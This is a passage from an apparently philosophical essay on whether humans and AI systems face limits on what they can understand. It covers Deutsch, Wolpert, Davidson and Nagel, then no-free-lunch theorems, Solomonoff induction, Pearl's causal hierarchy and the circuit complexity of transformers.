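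Deutsch acknowledges this, describing the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas that is "far too large to be searched exhaustively", with no fixed objective and no sure test of truth. On his account, creativity makes the search possible. So universal computation alone doesn't support the conclusion, which also depends on the claim that a mind creative enough to find some explanations could find any of them. But a mind might be good at finding one kind of theory and hopeless at finding another.

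The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that if more speed and memory would not help us, Rees is really claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes this reply at length.

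Saying that some things are beyond human understanding does not seem to require a belief in magic. Rees can say that the world is perfectly explicable, just not to us. Chimpanzees are surrounded by things that have ordinary scientific explanations, which they will never discover. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees, unlike humans, are not explainers at all. But this assumes that there is only one kind of explainer, which is the point in dispute. He offers some evidence for it, since several mental abilities seem to have arrived together in humans, though he calls his view of AI a guess and says that he assumes "tentatively" that the abilities come together.

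He could also say that if aliens understood something we didn't, we could simulate an alien. But we would first have to find the alien's program, which is again the problem of finding the right program, and we might run it without understanding it. One commenter in the same discussion compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for producing Chinese answers. The man has no imaginative understanding of the conversation, but he and his rulebook might still give reliable answers. Similarly, a scientist with a simulated alien would at least have representational access to whatever the alien knew.

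Deutsch also says that if a program is a real thinker, nobody should be able to work out in advance which ideas it can never have. But a program could meet this condition and still have such limits, as long as its designers couldn't tell what they were. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* dismisses his optimism as wishful thinking, which is harsh. Deutsch has a good argument that no computation is reserved for a special kind of mind, but a much weaker one that every mind capable of science could discover every theory.

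### Wolpert on finite strings of symbols

David Wolpert thinks the tools Deutsch admires are signs of how limited we are. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he observes that every mathematical proof is a finite sequence of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols. We also state our physics in mathematics, so all our knowledge of the deepest features of the world has this form.

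Human speech also takes the form of strings. Wolpert suspects that we write mathematics in strings because we evolved to talk in strings, and that we notice only the parts of reality that fit. This would explain why our language seems to suit the laws of nature, which some people regard as luck. An ant that could think only in scent trails might likewise find that the universe seemed to run on scent trails. Wolpert has similar doubts about category theory, which shows that almost all fields of mathematics are variations on one very simple structure of objects and arrows. Most mathematicians find this beautiful, but Wolpert says it may only show that the people who invented those fields had simple minds.

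Wolpert's most memorable example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism. Like Dennett's monkey, it can't understand questions about physics, but it also has no notion of a question. Wolpert asks whether there could be other notions, just as basic and just as necessary for understanding reality, that human brains cannot form.

He thinks there very probably are. One of his reasons, which McGinn shares, is that brains use energy, so our ancestors evolved only the abilities they needed. If a complete science requires some ability that was useless on the savanna, we should expect to lack it. He calls it a "simple assumption" that such an ability exists, but someone who agrees with Deutsch would deny it.

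Boudry and colleagues answer this type of reasoning with a story. Alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and find a species that evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects in weak gravity. They report that these creatures will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Our biology has hardly changed since then, yet we have the theory of curved space-time. Wolpert's answer is that tools and culture have greatly enlarged the abilities we started with but may never have given us a new kind of ability. It is hard to tell whether he is right, because there is no agreed way to count kinds of ability. Algebra, for example, could be a new kind or an elaborate use of the ability to talk.

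Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. Every other species that has ever lived lacks the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. By Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, if *n* trials have all given the same result, the probability that the next will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion species as the trials, the probability that humans also lack these abilities is about 0.999999999.

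Wolpert admits that the argument is crude, but the same reasoning also leads to a false conclusion. No other species can do algebra, so by the same rule we should be almost certain that humans can't either. Laplace's rule assumes that we know nothing relevant about the next case except the earlier results, but we know a lot about how humans differ from other species.

He also argues that because the range of mental abilities among living things has kept growing, except during mass extinctions, future organisms will probably have abilities that no living species has. That is plausible, but a new ability may only be another way to find out the same things. Bats, for example, use sonar to detect walls and moths, which we can see.

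### Whether the argument undermines itself

Wolpert's essay is itself a finite string of symbols. If such strings leave out most of reality, they might leave out whatever would prove him wrong. He replies that the mere possibility of error is not a reason to reject an argument. He compares his position to that of mathematicians, who know from Kurt Gödel's work that their systems are incomplete but still trust their theorems. Similarly, quantum mechanics gives a tiny probability that a lion will appear beside you on the sofa, but physicists don't worry about it.

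The lion is a poor comparison because its probability is negligible, whereas Wolpert thinks it very likely that our strings miss a great deal. The comparison with incompleteness is better. His argument doesn't refute itself, just as a map that omits most of a city's streets can be accurate about the ones it shows and can include a note that some are missing.

A more serious problem is what Wolpert means by "conceive". Logicians have studied infinitely long sentences in ordinary, finite papers. Wolpert says that such papers only refer to infinite structures, which we cannot hold in our minds. But coordinates only refer to a tesseract in the same sense, and mathematicians know plenty about tesseracts. Much of what he describes is a lack of imaginative understanding. To show more than that, he would need a structure that no finite string could define. He raises that possibility at the end of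 his list of speculations, but says he has no idea what some of them mean.

Wolpert hopes that AI will help to settle the matter. He expects us to have successors with much greater mental abilities within 50 to 100 years, either biological ones or machines, and he suggests that we simply ask them whether there are things we cannot conceive. He thinks the machines are likely to be networks of many interacting AIs. They might trade using smart contracts, which are programs that enforce agreements automatically. Since such contracts can contain any program, no general method can predict what they will all do. (The AIs would have no such method either, so this does not by itself make them wiser than we are.)

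We could learn something by asking an artificial reasoner whether there are things we cannot conceive. If it answered "yes", we would understand the answer. We would then know that such things exist, provided we trusted the machine, but we would not know what they are.

### Machines built from the same symbols

Wolpert's worry about finite strings applies to any machine that runs on a digital computer, because its program, weights, memory and output are all finite strings. If some part of reality cannot be captured in finite strings, no digital computer of any size will capture it. Wolpert mentions analog devices that might in theory compute more than a Turing machine can, but today's artificial reasoners are not among them.

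Wolpert's essay contains two possible limits, one on what finite strings can express and one on which notions a mind can form. The paramecium illustrates the second. It lacks the notion of a question because it is a single cell, even though we can write down what a question is. A digital machine is subject to any limit on finite strings, but it need not share a human inability to form some notion that strings can express.

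A network's weights might encode a notion that no human sentence expresses, because the patterns in them need not correspond to English words. Training on human text makes a language model more likely to learn human notions, but a program that learns by trial and error, without human examples, is less likely to end up with them.

### Davidson and Nagel on what cannot be translated

Donald Davidson would have objected to all this talk of notions that we could never express. Philosophers and anthropologists often say that different cultures or creatures have different conceptual schemes, meaning different systems of concepts for organising experience. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that the idea is unintelligible. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains, he associates a scheme with a set of languages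 that can be translated into one another. A really different scheme would then be a language that we could not translate into ours. His argument against this goes roughly:

1. A different scheme would be a language whose sentences were largely true but which we could not translate.
2. We understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true only by translating them into our own.
3. So we cannot make sense of a different scheme.

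The second premise comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. To say what makes the German sentence true, we had to translate it into English. Davidson thinks we cannot understand what truth in a language is without pairings like this one. He also thinks that if a creature made noises we could never interpret, we would have no reason to believe it was speaking.

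Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They can talk and understand a good deal, but will never understand general relativity. Nagel argues that if nobody else existed, and one of these people took up philosophy and argued that there could be no truths beyond their language, he would be wrong. Nagel sees no reason why we could not be in the same position compared with some possible higher beings, whether or not any exist. Thomas writes in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos* that Nagel accuses his opponents of cutting reality down to size and detects a kind of idealism in Davidson.

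Nagel and Davidson may disagree less than Nagel thought. According to *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, a child may know all the words needed to state a truth and still be unable to conceive of it. Our own language might likewise express truths that we cannot conceive of. Davidson could then hold that our language can express every truth, and Nagel could still hold that we cannot conceive of some of them.

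Nagel seems right on the main question. Davidson's argument shows how hard it would be to identify an alien concept, but we can understand the claim that such concepts exist by thinking about what children do not yet understand. The analogy shows only that such concepts are possible, not how many there are or whether they matter.

Davidson's question about evidence is still worth asking about machines. When researchers find a pattern inside a network that matches nothing people say, they need a reason to think it is a concept rather than noise. If the pattern helps a chess program win games, they have such a reason, even though the program doesn't talk.

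### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. To find one, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it rejected, and searched for a direction along which the preferred ones consistently scored higher. They counted a concept as new only if it was easier to reconstruct from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, and as teachable only if a weaker version of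 the network chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts that passed. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new set. The sample is very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn something from a machine's concepts that human chess had not taught them.

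They also learned it from examples alone, without a translation. One mind may therefore be able to learn a concept from another even when neither has a word for it.

The experiment cannot show that people can learn every concept a machine has. Schut and colleagues discarded the concepts that a weaker network failed to learn, and those are the most likely to be beyond us. Chess is also a favourable case because the players already knew the board, the pieces and the aim of the game, so every new concept was about things they could see.

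### Whether networks converge

Wolpert's worry would seem less pressing if every capable mind ended up with much the same concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested something similar about neural networks, that their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and learn more tasks. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that large networks are better able to find representations that work for many.

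Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by checking whether the same things were neighbours in both. For example, if an image model represents a picture of a beagle as most similar to pictures of a spaniel and a terrier, a language model agrees with it if it represents the captions the same way. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models, though neither had been trained on the other's kind of data. But the best score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

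Rishi Jha and colleagues reported stronger evidence in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a piece of text. They trained a program to convert one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text in both forms. For some pairs of models, the converted embeddings had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the second model's own embeddings of the same texts, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This suggests that the models arrange texts in much the same way.

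In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some of the apparent convergence was an artefact. Some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. After the researchers corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The representations of networks trained on images and networks trained on text still partly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

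There is evidence that networks partly agree, but it does not show why. One explanation is that the world has a structure that any good learner will discover. Another is that people took the photographs and wrote the captions and text, so every network learned from the same human selection. The models that Jha and colleagues compared had all learned from human writing. If the second explanation is right, the networks could agree and still all lack the same concepts. A better test would compare networks that learned from sources with less human influence, such as raw readings from a radio telescope and a microphone on the sea floor, though it would be hard to decide which readings ought to match.

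## What a learning system cannot extract from its data

Networks that learn from the same photographs and text may all miss whatever people left out of them. But even from a complete and accurate record of everything observed so far, a learner could not work out what to expect in cases it has not seen. David Wolpert, whose essay on finite strings came up in the previous section, proved some of the best-known results about this problem, the no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s.

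### Why a learner needs a bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 8 kinds. Suppose a bowl's kind determines whether it is tasty. Then there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty, and the learner has to find the true one by tasting.

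After tasting five kinds, the learner can discard every rule that gets any of them wrong. Each of the other three kinds could still be tasty or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules remain, all of which fit the data. If the learner guesses that all three untasted kinds are tasty, it gets three right under one rule, two right under three rules, one right under another three, and none right under the last. That makes 12 correct guesses out of 24. Any other set of guesses gets the same total, because for each untasted kind, four of the remaining rules make it tasty and four don't.

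So if we count the eight rules equally, a learner that continues the pattern it has seen does no better than one that reverses it. Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. He included cross-validation, in which engineers try several methods on examples held back from training and keep the one that does best. Averaged over all possible rules, keeping the worst would work equally well. The average error rises with the number of possible labels, and in the version of the theorem in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), a learner choosing among ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten.

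To do better than this, the learner needs an inductive bias. Suppose it assumes that only one feature matters, so that the true rule is something like "hot bowls are tasty" or "smelly bowls are not". Any two such rules disagree about at least four of the eight kinds. Since only three kinds are untasted, at most one rule can fit the five the learner has tasted. If the assumption is true, the learner will get the other three right, but if it is false, the learner could get all three wrong.

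### How many examples are enough

A bias also reduces the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a botanist records 20 yes-or-no features of each mushroom and assumes that a mushroom is poisonous exactly when it has every feature on a certain list. Each feature is either on the list or not, so her hypothesis class *H* contains 2²⁰ lists, or about a million. She collects *m* mushrooms at random, finds out which are poisonous, and picks any list that fits them all.

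Call a list bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of mushrooms. A bad list gets a random mushroom right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all *m* right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad lists, so the chance that any of them fits all her mushrooms is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough that

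*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 20 × (13.86 + 4.61), or about 369.4. So if the true list is in her class, 370 mushrooms give her a 99% chance of picking a list that misclassifies at most 5% of mushrooms from the same woods.

Now suppose she makes no assumption about the rule and allows every function of the 20 features. There are 2^(2²⁰) such functions, and the formula gives a sample size of about 14.5 million mushrooms. That is nearly fourteen times the number of possible feature combinations, which is 1,048,576.

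The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and fewer might sometimes do. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald also report a textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem that rules out a large reduction. If a learner sees examples of no more than half the possible inputs, its expected error is at least a quarter for some function that another learner would learn without error.

This fits Chomsky's claim that the same structure gives a mind both its scope and its limits. The botanist can learn from 370 mushrooms only because she never considers rules such as "poisonous if it has exactly one of these two features". But the theorem doesn't show that all learners must miss any particular rule. A function that one learner fails to learn may be easy for another, and an engineer can give a machine a different hypothesis class. The botanist may even discover that her class is too small. If the true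 rule is not a list, she will probably find eventually that no list fits her mushrooms.

### Whether the world is simple enough to learn

The main objection to Wolpert's conclusion is that he counted all the possible rules equally. That amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decided whether each kind of bowl was tasty, in which case you could never learn anything about some kinds by tasting others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that he gave no good reason for this assumption. Wolpert had argued that, across all ways of weighting the rules, as many weightings favour one learner as favour another. But he counted the weightings equally too, so the same objection applies.

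Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker claim, which needs no averaging. For any fixed method of drawing conclusions from data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. They add that many standard methods take a hypothesis class as an input along with the data, so we can justify a method relative to the class. The botanist's guarantee is relative in this way, because it assumes that the true rule is one of her lists. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise holds that no choice of class has an absolute justification.

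Whether a particular bias suits the actual world is partly an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) studies it using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Nearly all strings of bits are about as complex as they could be, and no more than about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. But real datasets are highly compressible. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in image and tabular datasets, most of the compressed files were much smaller than the plain lists of labels, even including the size of the network.

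Networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into pictures and trained a network designed for images on them. The network fitted the correct labels better than random ones, although the pictures had no meaningful spatial structure. GPT-3 favoured number sequences that short formulas could generate, and larger versions favoured them more strongly. Even language models with random weights somewhat favoured simple sequences, so the bias does not come entirely from training.

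A preference for simplicity can make up for an enormous hypothesis class. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues use depends on the complexity of the hypothesis the learner chooses, not on the size of the class. Suppose a learner allows every function but chooses one that takes 1,000 bits to write down. After 100,000 examples, there is a 99% chance that its error rate on new cases is at most about six percentage points above its error rate on the examples.

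This seems a good answer to the claim that no learner is better than any other. It is weaker evidence that everything is learnable, because people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. They don't train networks to predict lottery numbers, for example. Telephone numbers also have no short description, so knowing a million of them won't tell you the next person's. Any learner, even one with a preference for simplicity, has to look such facts up one at a time.

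### Admitting every computable hypothesis

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that excludes no hypothesis a computer can express. It is based on a hypothetical universal computer that gets its program from coin tosses. A particular program of *n* bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines Solomonoff's prior for a string as the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. We predict the next bit of a sequence by comparing the prior for the sequence followed by a 0 with the prior for the sequence followed by a 1.

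If a 1,000-bit program generates everything we will ever observe, the method will make at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however much data we collect. That program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the prior probability of our data can never fall below that. Each time the method favours the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most half, so the prior probability of our data falls by at least half, which can happen at most 1,000 times.

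A similar result holds when the sequence is partly random. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), the only remaining conditions are that the reference machine is universal and that a computer could calculate the true probabilities. Deutsch's problem of finding one theory among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs therefore requires a great deal of computation but not much data. Solomonoff's method requires more computation than any computer can do.

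Calculating the prior requires knowing which programs eventually print our data. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything may print the data on the next step or run forever and never print it, and Turing's work implies that no general method can determine which. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that there are infinitely many versions of the prior, depending on the choice of universal machine, and that none is computable.

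We can approximate the prior by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of those that print the data. This estimate never falls as the calculation continues, but a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) classes these predictions as limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right value, though in general we cannot tell how close any of them is.

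No program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. For any program that always predicts the next bit, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its answers, so another program could predict correctly every bit that the first gets wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss several theorems of this type that Gordon Belot collected.

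This limits, in principle, everything that computes, and it doesn't depend on counting all sequences equally. But the sequence is very contrived. Predicting it is like playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who has a copy of your brain. The sequence is also roughly as complex as the predictor, so the argument doesn't show that there is anything simple a large network must fail to learn.

### What watching leaves open

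A learner that only watches cannot answer some questions, even with unlimited data and computation. Suppose it watches two lamps, X and Y. Every second, either both are on or both are off, and each happens half the time. Two hypotheses could explain this. In the first, a fair coin toss decides whether X is on, and a wire makes Y do the same. In the second, a hidden coin toss controls both lamps, and neither lamp affects the other.

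The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same observations. No amount of observation would give the learner evidence for one over the other. Solomonoff's method would predict the lamps well, but it could prefer one hypothesis only because that hypothesis had a shorter program.

If someone intervenes to turn X on, Y will certainly be on if a wire connects them, but only half the time if the hidden coin controls Y. Doing this ten times should settle the matter, since unconnected lamps would match all ten times with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Lewis's swapped properties were a worse case because no experiment would help.

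The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three layers. The table below uses examples partly from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026):

| Layer | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
| Interventional | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would my headache have gone away if I hadn't taken the aspirin? |

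Pearl writes P(Y = 1 | X = 1) for the probability that Y is on when we see that X is on. In the lamp example, this is 1 under both hypotheses. He writes P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) for the probability that Y is on when we turn X on ourselves. This is 1 with the wire but ½ with the hidden coin. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) compares the "do" to an experiment such as a randomised controlled trial, where researchers decide by chance who receives a drug.

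The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) set out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, generalises the lamp example. In almost all causal models, information from one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. "Almost all" here means roughly that a model chosen at random from the full continuous range would have zero probability of being an exception. So a learner generally needs experimental results or prior assumptions about causes to know what an action would do.

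Such assumptions are common in science. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes how researchers consider only some of the possible causal models, often based on expert knowledge. If an electrician tells the learner that nothing else controls both lamps and that Y cannot affect X, then watching the lamps is enough, because only a wire from X to Y could explain why they always match. The electrician's information works as an inductive bias, and the learner's conclusion depends on that information being correct.

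Experiments can leave questions open too. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. This could happen if the drug does nothing, or if it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. A woman who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second.

We cannot tell from the trial which story is true, because nobody can both give her the drug and withhold it. Pearl makes this point in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). A blood test that identified the two kinds of patient in advance would help, since researchers could then run a separate trial on each kind.

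### Experiments in the training text

A language model learns by predicting text rather than by switching lamps on and off, but much of what it reads is about people doing things. A laboratory report might record that lamp Y came on 51 of the 100 times that researchers turned on lamp X. Anyone who reads this and trusts it can rule out the wire without going near the lamps. Most doctors know what drugs do in the same way, from reading about trials that other people ran.

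The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out causal knowledge in a model trained on text. The model doesn't intervene in the world during training, but its text contains results from people who did. The model depends on those people having reported their results accurately, and it may have learned the words without being able to apply them to a new case. If nobody has done the relevant experiment and existing knowledge doesn't imply the answer, neither the model nor human readers can know it.

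A model with tools can do some experiments. If it changes one line of a program and runs the program again, it has intervened in the program and can observe the effect. The limit imposed by purely passive learning therefore depends on how a machine is used, and giving the machine something to act on can remove that limit.

### Learners that revise their own representations

Acting may also help a machine decide whether to change how it represents the world. Most learning systems use features or categories their designers chose. Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, considers a robot that could invent its own, perhaps progressing from coloured pixels to objects with positions.

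Such a robot would need a way to check that its new scheme still described the same things as its old one. If it merged colour and shape into a single quality, allowing only one colour for each shape, it could no longer tell a red cube from a blue cube. Nothing in the new scheme would reveal the loss. Windridge, borrowing from Kant, calls this the problem of "noumenal continuity".

His solution is to build new concepts on top of old ones and to tie each new concept to an action. A robot that already has the concept of an object might discover by accident that one object can go inside another, and so form the concept of a container. It can then check whether a particular thing is a container by trying to put something in it. It can also check whether the concept is worth keeping by seeing whether it allows a shorter description of what the robot can do, which it probably wouldn't in a world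 with only one container.

Windridge thinks that a robot can doubt its map and its position, but it must start by assuming that it issued a particular command, such as "turn left". If someone consistently swapped its commands for left and right, the robot could not tell the swap from a corresponding change in the layout of the world.

Windridge concludes that only an embodied learner could have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He thinks a brain that had only ever watched the world through a camera would not even divide it into objects. This seems too strong. One of his own reasons for representing objects is that a few moving things take far fewer numbers to describe than thousands of changing pixels. A passive viewer could also use this shorter description, provided that things moved in front of the camera, and could test it by predicting what the camera would show next. Watching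 would be less useful for learning what happens when you push something.

Embodiment also requires very little. Windridge counts a web crawler as embodied because it has a location and can move between pages. By that standard, a language model that can follow links is embodied too.

A learner that revises its representations is still subject to the no-free-lunch theorems. If a fixed procedure determines when and how it revises them, that procedure is part of its method for drawing conclusions from data, and that method will fail in some situations. Revision can take a machine well beyond the concepts it started with. But to say what kind of reasoner it is, we have to include the procedure and ask which representations the procedure could ever reach.

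### Learning problems that standard mathematics cannot settle

In ordinary yes-or-no classification, a hypothesis class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, showed that no test of this sort works for every learning problem. They also found a problem whose learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics.

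In their problem, an unknown probability distribution picks points between 0 and 1, and only finitely many points can come up. The learner sees a sample and has to name a finite set of points that contains at least two thirds of the probability. They compare this to choosing an advertisement for a website without knowing who will visit. Each advertisement appeals to a certain set of people, and the owner wants the one that will appeal to the most visitors.

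They proved that this is possible exactly when two players can win a certain game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends some of them to Bob, who must reply with a finite set that includes all of Alice's points. If the points were whole numbers, Alice could just send the largest, and Bob could reply with every whole number up to it. This doesn't work for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them are smaller than any positive number Alice sends.

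The number of points Alice has to send depends on how many real numbers there are. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, but there might be other sizes of infinity in between. If there are none, the points can be arranged so that each has no more predecessors than there are whole numbers. Alice can then send the last of her points in this arrangement. Its predecessors can be put in a numbered list, and she also sends whichever of her remaining points comes last on that list. Bob replies with those two points and everything before the second one on the list.

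Each additional size of infinity in between requires one more point. If there are infinitely many such sizes, no fixed number of points is enough, and the problem is unlearnable. ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that there are infinitely many.

The result has little direct bearing on machines. In a 2017 preprint, *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, Ben-David and his co-authors concede that their case "may not arise in practical ML applications". Reyzin also says, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, that the result might not turn out to be practically important.

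Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, explains that the theorem is about whether a learning function exists, even one that no program could carry out. The function that wins the game relies on an ordering of the real numbers that no algorithm could use. The difficulty also disappears if we allow only numbers whose digits a computer could calculate, because there are no more of those than there are whole numbers. Taylor constructs another example using only algorithms and such numbers, by making a learning problem depend on whether a certain program ever halts, but admits that the example feels illegitimate.

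Mathematicians have since found other examples. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) study learners that see only positive examples, such as medical records that list people who have a disease but rarely confirm that anyone doesn't have it. They describe a hypothesis class that a learner can learn if it is allowed to make random choices. ZFC cannot settle whether any learner could succeed without them. The example again needs a very large infinite set of possible inputs. When there are no more inputs than whole numbers, three conditions on the class determine whether it is learnable.

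These theorems limit what mathematicians can prove about learning, but they don't identify any fact about the world that a machine could not learn. They also allow learning rules that no computer could carry out, whereas a real machine must compute its answers with limited time and memory.

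## What limited computation keeps a reasoner from working out

Anyone who knows the rules of chess has enough information to determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has worked it out. The standard formal model of knowledge does not allow this kind of ignorance. In that model, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world that fits the agent's information. If White can force a win, this follows from the rules, so it is true in every world with those rules, and in the model everyone who knows the rules knows it. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, call this the problem of logical omniscience. Agents in the model know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know, which no finite reasoner does.

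Halpern and Pucella examine four ways to repair the model:

- simply list the sentences an agent knows, without requiring their consequences to be on the list (the syntactic approach)
- let the agent know only those consequences it is aware of
- let it know only what its own algorithm can work out (algorithmic knowledge)
- allow it to consider "impossible worlds", such as one where the rules of chess are the same but a different player can force a win

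Algorithmic knowledge seems the most useful notion for machines, because it is close to the working definition of knowledge as a true representation from a reliable process. But it needs a time limit. A simple program that tries every line of play would eventually settle the chess question, so without a limit we would have to say the program knows the answer before it starts searching.

### From "in principle" to "with these resources"

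Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Suppose a machine must find out whether some of 100 objects together weigh exactly one tonne. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 10³⁰. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ selections a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more objects in that time, because each extra object doubles the number of selections.

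A better method helps much more than a faster machine. The first machine could split the objects into two groups of 50, list the 10¹⁵ or so possible totals for each group, sort the lists and look for a total from each that together make a tonne. This would take less than a second if the machine had enough memory for the lists. But the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of objects, so this method would also be hopeless with 400 objects.

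Complexity theorists usually count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that even once we know something is computable, how efficiently we can compute it is more than a practical matter. He thinks efficiency bears on the nature of mathematical knowledge, on logical omniscience and on induction. He seems right, at least about machines, because any universal computer can eventually run any program. If we ignored time and memory, computers would hardly differ in what they can work out.

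A shortage of time is a limit in principle only for a reasoner with a fixed amount of computation built in, such as a transformer that answers immediately.

### What a transformer can compute before it writes anything

Nearly all language models are transformers or include transformer layers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The layer processes all the tokens at once, which makes training fast. But a transformer with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of processing before it produces its next token, whether the question is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

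Theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits made of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs replace each part of each layer with a small circuit. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

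TC⁰ includes many problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers. It also includes simple cases of state tracking, which means working out the final state of something after a list of changes. Suppose a light switch comes with a thousand instructions, each either "flip" or "leave". Its final position depends only on where it started and the number of flips, and a circuit can count all the flips at once.

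Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe a harder case. Five cups in a row hold balls A, B, C, D and E, and the instructions swap the contents of two cups at a time:

- at the start: A B C D E
- swap cups 1 and 3: C B A D E
- swap cups 3 and 5: C B E D A
- swap cups 4 and 2: C D E B A

Ball E ends up in cup 3. If we exchanged the first two instructions, it would end up in cup 1, so counting the swaps is not enough. With four cups or fewer, we can still break the problem into counting problems like the light switch, but with five we can't. (The same property of five objects explains why no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree.)

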